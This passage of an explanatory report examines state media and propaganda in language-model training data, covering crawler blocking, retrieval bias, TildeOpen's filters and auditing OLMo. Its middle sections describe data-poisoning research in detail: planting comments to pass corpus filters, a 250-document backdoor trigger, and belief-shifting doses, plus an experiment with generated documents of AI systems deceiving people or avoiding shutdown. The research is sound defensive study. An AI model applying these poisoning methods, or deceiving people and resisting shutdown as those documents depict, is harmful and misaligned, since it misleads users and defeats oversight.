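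FineWeb2 contains 166,000 Uyghur pages, of which about 30,000 come from state media. One newsroom publishing 40 articles a day could write that many in two years. In a single English crawl, 30,000 pages would be less than 0.02 percent of the total. Governments often keep publishing in languages with too few readers for private publishers to make a profit, and much of the other web text in these languages is poor quality, so a developer can't easily replace what state outlets provide.

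A high share of state media doesn't necessarily mean propaganda. State media also supply 7.7 percent of pages in Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian), 6.8 percent in Māori and 6.4 percent in Scottish Gaelic, all from independent broadcasters. But the supply of text in these languages depends heavily on whether a few publishers allow crawlers. The Gaelic pages very probably come from the BBC, which now blocks CCBot, and FineWeb2's data ends too early to show most of the effect of that block.

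Li and colleagues do not divide each language's total by country, so the totals don't show which government is behind the pages. This matters for Uyghur because Chinese state outlets publish in it, but so does Radio Free Asia, which frequently reports on repression in Xinjiang. The 2025 labels count both as controlled, although a model would learn opposite things from them.

American cuts to international broadcasting have also left less text to compete with local state media. According to State Media Monitor, Voice of America was broadcasting in eight languages in October 2026, down from 49 before March 2025, although Radio Free Asia has resumed its Uyghur service.

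### Asking about disputed territory

Li and colleagues also tested whether state media change a model's answers through retrieval, but did not test training. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and asked four models which country each territory belonged to. Each question came in English and in the claimant countries' languages. In some runs, the model first received state media articles from either one claimant or all the claimants together. In others, it received Wikipedia articles or nothing.

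Retrieving Wikipedia articles made the English answers more accurate in seven of eight comparisons. Retrieving state media made them less accurate in eight of sixteen and more accurate in two. This contrast favors Wikipedia because the researchers also took their correct answers from it. The drop in accuracy with state media is more informative because it is measured against the same model answering without any articles.

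The researchers measured bias by comparing a model's accuracy in the language of the country that controls a territory with its accuracy in the other claimants' languages. A model that is right 80 percent of the time in the controlling country's language and 40 percent of the time in the others has a bias score of 100 percent. Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, scored over 100 percent when they were given only English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in. Articles from the same country's state media in its own language produced less bias. This may be because governments make their case more forcefully to foreigners, or because English text influences models more.

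When the models read articles from all the claimants, every model's answers varied less between languages, for both kinds of state media. However, this mix of articles also led to the largest drops in accuracy.

The experiment used models from 2024 and gave them only state media, which a real search engine would rarely do. But real searches come closer to that condition when publishers block crawlers. Tobitt reported that 71 percent of the top British and American news sites also block the crawlers that chatbots use for retrieval. If a user asks about a border dispute and the independent newspapers block the crawler, the chatbot may find only the two governments' accounts, or only one of them.

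### Paying for what publishers withhold

Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers. Harry Clarkson-Bennett of the *Telegraph*, whom Tobitt quotes, says that chatbots send publishers little traffic and that AI companies won't pay for the articles they train on. But *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that large publishers lost traffic after blocking crawlers. State-controlled outlets don't face this trade-off because their governments fund them.

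Blocking crawlers can therefore be sensible for each independent publisher even though it makes the training corpus worse for everyone. Publishers have no duty to give their work away to improve chatbots, and a model trained on that work may take readers from them. Developers who ignored the opt-outs would be overriding a legitimate choice and, in the European Union, breaking the law.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers adjust how they sample the pages they may still use. For state media, the imbalance is now too large to correct by repetition. To restore the 2013 balance in the latest crawl, a developer would have to repeat each independent page about 26 times, far more often than Olmo 3's developers repeated even their best pages. Discarding 96 percent of the controlled pages would also restore the balance, and would shrink the corpus by less than 0.2 percent. But the developer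 would have to trust labels like the one on USAGM, and the model would still lack the independent reporting.

Licensing can bring that reporting back while respecting publishers' rights. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, have agreements with OpenAI and admit its crawlers while blocking others. Blocking supports such deals because a company has no reason to pay for text it can take for free. But each agreement covers only one buyer. Common Crawl gets no text from these deals, so the reporting is still missing from the open corpora that universities, non-profits and smaller companies use. Developers also have little commercial reason to license news in Turkmen or Belarusian, where a few thousand articles would make the most difference.

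This is the best argument for a public-interest corpus, a shared collection that any developer could use on the same terms. Public broadcasters could supply much of it, since they depend less on advertising and have already produced news in many small languages at public expense. Public money could pay private publishers and freelance writers for their share. But a government that pays for the corpus may want to decide what goes into it, and that control would give it more direct influence on models than any state broadcaster has now. Broadcasters and publishers would need to choose the articles themselves, under contracts that prevent the government from removing unwelcome ones.

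## Experiments with planted text: how much survives filtering and what it changes

Researchers can run controlled experiments on small models that would be too expensive on commercial ones. They train one model on data that includes text they planted and a similar model on data without it, then compare the two. Because they know what they added, they can measure how much text it takes to change a model's answers, which auditors of commercial chatbots can only guess. They can also run planted text through a developer's filters and measure how much gets through.

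### From a public comment to a training corpus

A state can put text on other people's websites by posting comments. Earlier work had looked at narrower routes, such as expired domains and timed edits to Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a posted comment would end up in a training corpus, with a method called HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities: that a page in Common Crawl has a comment section, that a comment's text survives crawling and extraction, and that the page then passes the corpus's filters.

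Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl and found them on 3.4 percent. They then took saved copies of such pages, replaced real comments with planted questions and answers of about 37 words, and ran the copies through the tools used for Olmo 3. The planted text survived extraction 71.9 percent of the time. Of the pages that got this far, 28.8 percent passed the rules on length, repetition and symbols. The English filter let through 40.4 percent of those, and 47.1 percent of the remainder scored high enough for quality, so about 5.5 percent passed all the filters. The probability of inclusion is therefore

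0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 percent.

At that rate, getting 250 planted comments into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts (250 divided by 0.0013). Most would fail immediately because only about 6,500 of the pages would have a comment section.

The planted text made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. The filters score the page as a whole, and 37 words rarely change the score. This may also be why having GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds did not significantly improve survival. The researchers suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the main text.

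To avoid harming live websites and their users, the researchers tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves. The estimate of 0.13 percent therefore assumes that anyone can post on every page with a comment section, which probably makes it too high. In the researchers' breakdown, only about 23 percent of pages with comments let people post without an account. If those were the only usable pages, the probability would fall to 0.03 percent, and 250 inclusions would take more than 800,000 attempts. Moderators and spam filters would raise that number further.

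Someone would have to comment on every page in Common Crawl that has a comment section to reach 0.13 percent of its documents. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 corpus, which is 0.067 percent. But each comment would be only a small part of its page, whereas a Wikipedia article is entirely Wikipedia's text.

Advertisements, which also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, are not a workable route into training data. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Scripts fill the slots only when someone opens the page in a browser, so Common Crawl misses the advertisements, just as it missed the Glassbridge articles. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages with scripts running, most of the advertisements appeared in frames that text extraction could not reach.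 The little text they extracted came from Google's suggestion links or from stray code.

HalfLife does not cover the more common case, in which a state publishes on its own websites and the main obstacle is getting the crawler to visit them.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained the larger models on more text, as developers do in practice, so the largest received 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into this text, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

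The backdoor did not work with 100 planted documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller in the larger one. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

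Earlier work had measured planted text as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted text amounting to 0.1 percent of the corpus, which for a commercial model would mean billions of tokens. But they trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so their main results could not show whether the share or the amount of planted text mattered. Souly and colleagues separated the two and concluded that backdoors get easier to plant as models grow, because the larger corpus offers more places to put the documents while the number required barely changes.

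This result is about triggers and doesn't directly bear on opinions. A model with the backdoor answers questions about Ukraine or Taiwan as it otherwise would until somebody types the trigger, so the result is weak evidence for DFRLab's prediction about the Pravda pages.

A fixed number of documents probably suffices because the trigger appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so another billion pages of ordinary text do little to weaken what the model learned from the planted documents. A claim about who owns Crimea is different because thousands of other pages address the same question.

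The number of planted documents needed also depends on the behaviour they are meant to produce. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a more complex backdoor could survive post-training and grew stronger as models got larger, but 2,500 documents produced it in only 1.4 percent of tests. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned a backdoor from 500 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. In further runs, 1,500 planted examples worked even among 400,000 clean ones, while the effect of 500 weakened as the researchers added clean text. Dilution can therefore matter when the number of planted examples is close to the minimum needed.

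Graf and colleagues combined their estimate with Souly's to argue that an attacker could plant a backdoor by trying between 100,000 and a million web pages. This argument is shaky because the two groups planted very different texts. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a 37-word comment has about 50, so 250 comments would supply about 12,500 tokens, or about 3 percent of what the backdoor experiment used. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, gibberish survived in about 1 percent of documents, compared with 65 percent for claims that one brand was better than another.

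### Shifting a preference

Zhang and colleagues also ran an early test of whether planted pretraining text could change what a model treats as true. They planted conversations that favoured one of two products, such as HP over Epson printers, or that got a factual comparison wrong. After post-training, models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters still leaned towards the planted answers, even on questions that were not in the planted text. One answer from the largest model described Texas as smaller than California. They tested planted shares below 0.1 percent only for a gibberish backdoor, which worked at 0.001 percent, so the 0.001 percent figure does not apply to beliefs.

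Graf and colleagues later tested how smaller shares of planted text affect models' beliefs. They reused three of Zhang's product comparisons: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote short questions and answers that favoured the first company and planted them in the pretraining data of five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then compared two versions of each test answer, identical except for swapped company names, and recorded how often the model gave the higher probability to the version favouring the first company. Without planted text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5 percent of the time.

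That model was trained on about 52 billion tokens. Planted text making up 0.1 percent of them (52 million tokens) moved the base model 19.0 percentage points towards the planted preference, and 0.001 percent (520,000 tokens) moved it 11.2 points.

| Model size (parameters) | Share of planted tokens | Planted tokens (approximate) | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
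| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Adding more than a few million tokens of planted text made almost no further difference, perhaps because the additional text repeated the same passages. Each pair of companies had only 40 short passages, roughly 2,000 tokens in total. Even the smallest amount given to the largest model would repeat each passage about 260 times, and the largest amount about 26,000 times.

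Returns also diminished in a fine-tuning experiment with different documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model accepted them 8 percent of the time after one document per fact, 28 percent after 100, and 32 percent after 500.

The results for the 65-million and 709-million-parameter models suggest that planted text's share of the whole corpus is a poor measure of dose. With about 270,000 planted tokens, the two base models shifted by similar amounts, although the share was ten times lower for the larger one. The same was true with ten times as much planted text. However, the larger model may learn more from each passage, which would hide any effect of dilution. Dilution should also matter little in this case, because ordinary web text contains little about whether Citroën or Renault is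 better on rough rural roads, and adding more of it therefore adds few competing answers.

### What post-training removes

In Graf's 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on clean example answers cut the shift from 19.0 to 2.6 points at the highest dose and from 11.2 to 2.3 at the lowest. There were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so the remaining two or three points could be due to chance. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest dose, 40 percent of the shift remained in the smallest model, compared with 14 percent in the largest.

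Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in models up to 7 billion parameters, which seems to contradict Graf and colleagues' result. The amount of planted text cannot explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues planted far more per comparison. But Zhang's group took its post-training data from older public collections of conversations, while Graf's used the collection built for Olmo 3. Better post-training may remove more of the preference, but neither group tested this by applying both sets of data to the same model.

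Backdoors can be harder to remove, probably because clean examples never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the model's response to it. However, when Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model comply with harmful requests, ordinary safety training erased it. That training directly rewards refusing such requests, so it countered the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their 250-document backdoor would survive post-training, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

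The direction of the planted text also mattered in a larger experiment on a different subject, how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. In two versions, they added about 5.5 billion tokens of generated documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The systems behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with one good and one bad option.

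The base model without extra documents chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51 percent, and those about good behaviour lowered it to 9 percent. On scenarios for which the researchers had generated no documents, the documents about bad behaviour made no difference, while those about good behaviour lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent.

All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model that had seen bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Post-training therefore preserved the effect of the good examples, which matched the behavior it was meant to produce, but removed the opposing effect of the bad examples.

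This makes it hard to predict what would happen to propaganda. Post-training includes many examples of safe and helpful behaviour but probably very few about, say, a disputed island. It would therefore do less to counteract a planted claim about the island than a planted tendency to deceive people, so the claim might last longer. Tice and colleagues also used a dose of 1 percent, which is a thousand times the smallest dose in Graf's experiments and far more than any known influence operation has achieved.

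### Competing text

Most political claims face more opposing text in a corpus than a claim about cars does. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when true and false statements compete directly in *Layer of Truth*. They continued the pretraining of models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 simple facts. Some statements were true and others gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

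When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half were false, and to more than 55 percent when at least nine-tenths were false. The paper's abstract says that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" changes over 55 percent of answers, which overstates the effect when half the statements are false. In that case, the models' original training probably still favored the correct answers.

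The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number of false statements rose along with their share. The timing of the changes can roughly separate the effects of number and share. When every statement was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. When a tenth were false, the models had seen about 1,200 steps' worth of false statements by the end of training but rarely gave the false answers. The true statements therefore seem to have limited the effect of the false ones. The setting was artificial, though, because the models trained only on these statements, while a real corpus would scatter them among billions of pages on other subjects.

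False claims may influence a model more when they agree with each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59 percent of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule for each type of problem, models of all four sizes tested showed no preference for the correct ones. In another test, models preferred the correct rule to a different kind of consistent false rule, so consistency isn't always enough.

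News is much messier than algebra, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, a government that makes every newspaper print the same account has an advantage over one whose outlets contradict each other, as Waight and colleagues also expect.

How well a claim fits what the model has already learned also matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, though they used fine-tuning rather than pretraining. For each false fact, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents supporting it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Plausible falsehoods, such as a golfer's supposed refusal to join a new league, usually held up even when a second model argued against them over several turns.

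Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A state would therefore probably find it easier to plant a false detail about a little-known official than to make a model deny a famous event.

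There is little comparable evidence for real political text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the balance of opinion in the training data of three families of open models with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. The two were strongly correlated, at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation persisted in the one family the researchers could follow through post-training.

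The researchers did not change the balance of any dataset to see whether a model's positions would change too. The pretraining datasets also leaned in similar directions on the same issues, so comparing them offers little evidence of what a very different balance would do. Waight and colleagues did change the training text by training Llama on scripted news, but that stage included no competing text.

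If competition between texts matters, developers can add reliable text as well as remove propaganda. Tice and colleagues tested both adding and removing text in an experiment on AI behaviour. Filtering out documents related to AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data, lowered the rate of bad choices from 45 to 31 percent. Adding good examples, which made up 1 percent of the data, lowered it to 9 percent. The comparison is biased towards adding text, because the researchers generated those documents to match the test scenarios, whereas a developer would rarely know in advance which claims about a war needed an answer.

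### How much text a state would need

A few hundred documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to at least 13 billion parameters, almost regardless of the size of the corpus. Nobody has found a similar fixed number for planting beliefs. Findings about the Pravda network's influence depend heavily on how it is measured.

DFRLab found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl. If all of them passed the filters into a corpus as large as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, and each contained 500 tokens, they would supply 20 million tokens, or 0.0003 percent of the corpus. That share is about a third of the smallest that Graf and colleagues tested, and below any at which researchers have found an effect on beliefs. But 20 million tokens is nearly 40 times the 520,000 that moved their largest base model by 11 points.

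Neither comparison is quite right, because Graf's passages all promoted one preference while Pravda's pages cover thousands of subjects. A better measure of dose would be the planted text's share of everything in the corpus on the same question. This would explain why corpus size made little difference for brand preferences, which had little competing text, and why true statements protected the models in Churina and colleagues' experiment.

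By that measure, the Pravda pages could matter mainly on subjects that few other pages cover. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with little text online are particularly exposed for the same reason.

Comments would be a very inefficient way to plant this much text. Supplying 520,000 tokens would take about 10,000 comments that reach the corpus, which at HalfLife's rate means nearly eight million attempts. In the experiment, that many tokens produced one brand preference in a small model, and fine-tuning then removed most of it.

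The idea that dose depends on competing text is still a hypothesis. A direct test would vary the amounts of planted and opposing text independently, then put the models through realistic post-training. None of these belief experiments did all of this, and none pretrained a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Extrapolating to commercial models is risky, because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to corrupted text changes with its size and during training.

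## TildeOpen: a language model built with Russian propaganda filtered out

Developers can also try to remove propaganda before training starts. In March 2026 the Latvian company Tilde published *TildeOpen LLM*, a paper on an open model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. Tilde built the model mainly for languages such as Latvian and Estonian, which most models handle badly, but it also filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data. The developers write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this before. Outsiders can't check that claim, because most companies publish very little about how they filter their data.

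Tilde wanted the model to work well in Russian, so it had to include Russian text in the training data. That text amounts to 77.5 billion tokens, more than for any other language except English, French, German and Polish.

### The two filters

The first filter works on web addresses and applies to every language. The developers looked at the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed documents from any domain on their blocklists. These lists include known disinformation sites, the Russian outlets whose broadcasts the EU has banned since 2022, sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, and the Pravda network.

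Tilde's developers still found Russian documents full of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the text left after the first filter. So they added a second filter, for Russian only, based on a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. "Brigade", "shelling" and "front" might form one group, and "oven", "dough" and "sugar" another. The software finds the groups unaided, but a person has to read the typical words and decide what each group is about. The developers sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters this way and deleted those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people.

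The topic filter removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. If the removed documents were of average length, they held about 4 billion tokens, two-fifths as much as all the Latvian text in the corpus before repetition. State media sites supply about 1 percent of the Russian pages in FineWeb2, one of Tilde's sources, so most of the removed documents probably came from other sites.

The filter sorts documents by subject, regardless of the views they express. A report by the state agency TASS on the siege of Mariupol shares much of its vocabulary with one by Meduza, an independent Russian news site based in Latvia, so both could easily end up in the same deleted cluster. An article that blames the West for the price of bread might be kept because it falls in a cluster about food.

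### Whether the EU sanctions cover training

Tilde's developers call the removal of restricted domains "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". But the sanctions they cite restrict broadcasting and distribution, and it is doubtful that they apply to training. If they don't, the developers may need to defend the removal on other grounds.

The relevant article forbids operators to broadcast content from the listed outlets, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" broadcasting it. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in July 2026, in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026), a case about three people in Germany accused of posting RT videos on a blog funded by donations. The court held that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, however little they post and whether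 or not they run a business. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) define broadcasting as distributing content to an audience by any means, and extend the ban to search engines and hosting services.

Both definitions require an audience. When a developer copies an RT article and trains a model on it, nobody receives the article. Training alone therefore seems to fall outside the ban. Neither the judgment nor the Commission's guidance mentions training.

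Tilde could reply that training contributes to later broadcasting. A model that has memorised an RT article can recite it to the public, as Llama did with the one about biological weapons laboratories. The judges also interpreted the ban in light of its purpose of protecting Europeans from Kremlin propaganda, and they rejected readings that would leave loopholes. This argument is reasonable for models that recite articles, but much weaker for a model that has only become friendlier to the Kremlin, since it isn't reproducing any outlet's content. A developer could also comply by blocking the recited text in the model's output, without changing the training data.

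The ban is a far better fit for chatbots that fetch articles from the web. In a Reporters Without Borders test, some chatbots summarised articles from sanctioned outlets even after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The Insider reports that Reporters Without Borders wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and start infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. The Commission had already classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. OpenAI must now remove illegal content from the service or risk fines of up to 6 percent of its global revenue, according to the Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The test, the proposed EU action and the removal requirement all concern what a service shows its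 users.

Even if the EU ban applied to AI training, it would not cover disinformation sites on Tilde's lists that have no connection with a sanctioned outlet. It might cover the Pravda sites, although the first of them opened in June 2023 and the two EU regulations that the developers cite date from 2022. The European Commission treats new domains used to get round the ban as covered, and the Pravda network republishes sanctioned outlets. The developers also describe the Latvian regulator's decisions as binding across the EU, but the Commission calls the national lists it links to "indicative and non-exhaustive", and Latvia's is not among them.

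No law obliges anyone to train on RT, so Tilde was free to leave these sites out of its training data. Doing so was largely an editorial choice, as was the topic filter, which the developers do not claim was legally required.

### The case for treating Russian differently

The developers' argument for the topic filter is better than their legal one. Most Russian text on the web comes from Russia, where amendments to the criminal code in March 2022 made public opposition to the war punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Fear of prosecution under these amendments and the restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" makes Russian text on these subjects one-sided. Blocking state outlets cannot correct this, because private bloggers and companies face the same laws. Waight and colleagues' experiment supports this reasoning, since training on even ordinary Chinese web pages made Llama more favourable to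 the Chinese government.

The argument is strongest for text written since 2022. Web corpora also contain Russian text from many earlier years, when criticising the government's foreign policy carried less risk. A filter that used dates could keep more of this earlier text.

The developers also contrast Russian with the other languages in their corpus, which they say come from countries where people can express a plurality of views. That is too generous to Turkey, which has jailed many journalists and whose language is one of the 34 in the corpus. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries and found that models' answers varied gradually with press freedom, with no sharp line between one censored language and the rest. Russian may well deserve the strictest filter in this corpus, but the same reasoning supports a milder one for some of the other languages.

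### What the filter removes besides propaganda

Tilde's developers admit that strict filtering may deprive the model of some information about Russian society and culture, for example from discussion forums. The clearest case is the deletion of the LGBT clusters, which removes both hate speech and what gay Russians have written about their own lives. Russian law also suppresses this writing, so on this subject the filter adds to the effect of the censorship it was meant to correct.

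A more general objection is that a few people at one company decided which subjects were unsafe for the model to learn about in Russian. A government that wanted to remove dissent from a corpus could use the same method and pick different clusters. Tilde received EU and Latvian public funding and time on a European supercomputer. There is no evidence that the funders asked for the filter, but by using the Latvian regulator's list, the developers let a government agency decide part of what the model learned.

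In Tilde's defence, leaving the text in would also be a choice, and would let Russian legislators decide what the model learns about the war. Every developer selects text, usually with less explanation than Tilde, which disclosed its method and reasons. However, the paper names only the four themes, not the individual clusters. Publishing the clusters' keywords and a sample of the deleted documents would let Russian speakers judge how much of the text was propaganda.

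Filtering may also leave a model unable to recognise and rebut false claims. This risk is smaller for TildeOpen because the topic filter kept English, Polish and Ukrainian articles about the war, including those that debunk Russian claims. But the model may be less able to use that knowledge in Russian. In the Llama experiment, the effect of Chinese scripted news weakened when the researchers asked questions in other languages, and accurate information may also carry over only partly.

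Translation also needs Russian text about war, if only for the vocabulary. Tilde may have accidentally put some back when it fine-tuned TildeOpen to compare it with another model as a translator. The fine-tuning used 2 million documents, 65 percent of them built from news articles in a large web corpus. Each language was the translation target about 3 percent of the time, which suggests roughly 40,000 Russian news articles. The paper describes several quality checks on these articles but no propaganda filter.

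### An unmeasured benefit

Nobody knows whether the filters changed TildeOpen's answers. The developers did not train a version without them because training took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, which was too much to repeat. They also did not test the model for political bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda.

They explain that suitable bias tests did not exist for most of the model's languages. The Institute of the Estonian Language has since provided at least a partial one, a benchmark released in June 2026 that tests models on Russian propaganda in English, Estonian and Russian, according to Ars Technica. TildeOpen supports all three languages, but it is a base model, so someone would have to turn it into an assistant first. Even then, a good score would be hard to attribute to the filters, because TildeOpen differs from other models in many ways.

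Two smaller experiments could isolate the filters' effect. Tilde could train two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Graf and colleagues trained each of their 1.3-billion-parameter models in about nine hours on four servers. Or Tilde could continue training one copy of the finished model on the deleted documents and another on random Russian documents, then compare their answers, much as Waight and colleagues did with Llama. If the deleted documents shifted the answers no more than the random ones, the topic filter would have removed a good deal of Russian writing for little benefit.

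### Copies and exclusion lists

Domain lists miss text copied to other addresses. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes how RT and Sputnik put identical copies of their sites on domains that the EU has not blocked. Other websites reprint their articles, and Channel 24 reports that Insightnews Media found more than 500 such cases in ten EU countries, some of them word for word. These websites operate legally, so a list of sanctioned domains would not include them. In Waight and colleagues' study, only 12 percent of the documents that matched Chinese state text came from known government or news domains.

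The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which audited the ban in *Holding the line* (2025), criticised the European Commission for failing to keep a definitive list of even the sanctioned outlets' own web addresses, according to RBC-Ukraine.

GDI proposes a continually updated list of sites attributed to hostile states, mainly for use in web search. In its own test on Claude, a list of 191 sites reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But it made no clear difference to how many answers agreed with the contested claim (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, and other sites may have carried the same claims.

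Updating a list used to filter training data would help only with the next model. A developer could apply today's list to crawls from 2023 and remove sites that investigators exposed after those crawls.

Anyone who keeps such a list will have to defend it. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) gets some of its money from technology companies that license its exclusion list, and it has faced allegations of political bias, according to its Wikipedia article. GDI says on its website that the US government barred its chief executive, Clare Melford, from entering the country under an immigration policy that a federal court has since stayed.

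Developers could catch more copies by comparing every document with an archive of state media articles. This would find reprints at any address, but it would miss paraphrases and the Pravda network's machine translations, and it might delete articles that quote propaganda at length to refute it. More generally, screening documents one at a time can fail because training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

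### Keeping the text but limiting its influence

A developer can reduce the weight of suspect text instead of deleting it, for example by including only one in ten documents from a doubtful source. The training data would still contain the claims, but alongside more text that contradicts them. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, models rarely gave the false answer when only a tenth of the statements were false. This method works only where opposing text exists, and there is little opposing text about the war from inside Russia. A developer could add some by licensing articles from Russian outlets in exile.

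Labelling addresses the problem of ignorance more directly. The developer would add a line above each article stating, for example, that it came from RT and that the Russian government controls RT. Ideally, the model would then learn the article's claims as things RT reported. But it might learn the claims without the label, particularly if unlabelled copies remained in the corpus, so labelling needs testing before anyone relies on it. The labels would also depend on the same disputed classifications as a blocklist, though mislabelling an article does less damage than wrongly deleting it.

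Besides removing user comments or filtering them separately, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to find pages with new comments. For Russian, filtering comments separately would be better than removing them, because comments and forums contain much of the everyday speech that Tilde's developers worry about losing.

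### What the large developers say

The biggest AI companies have said little in public about removing state media from training data. After Demos found chatbots treating a sanctioned Russian foundation's claims as credible, Mistral told Nilsson-Julien that it invests in detecting and preventing disinformation, and OpenAI said it has teams that disrupt covert influence operations. A source familiar with Anthropic described a threat intelligence team and a model designed to present a range of perspectives. None of the three mentioned filtering training data.

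OpenAI made a similar distinction after the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study. Odessa Journal reports that the company was taking steps against state-linked falsehoods but attributed part of the problem to search results. That is fair, since the study tested chatbots that could search the web. Ten developers did not reply when invited to respond to NewsGuard's 2024 audit, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. In April 2026, the EU official Chiara Zannini urged AI companies to work together to detect LLM grooming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*).

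Any of the companies could have a blocklist like Tilde's without mentioning it, so their silence doesn't prove that they leave state media in their training data. If they do have blocklists, the lists have not kept out official Chinese phrases, since Waight and colleagues found that newer models complete these phrases more often than older ones do. Without access to the training data, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has no filter or one that misses copied text.

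## OLMo: what an audit can find when the whole training set is open

The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything an auditor of its OLMo models could want, including the text used in each stage of training, the order in which it was used, and copies of the models saved during training. Auditors can look up facts about OLMo that they would have to guess about ChatGPT or Claude, so OLMo gives a good idea of the most an audit of training data can achieve.

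### Searching the corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

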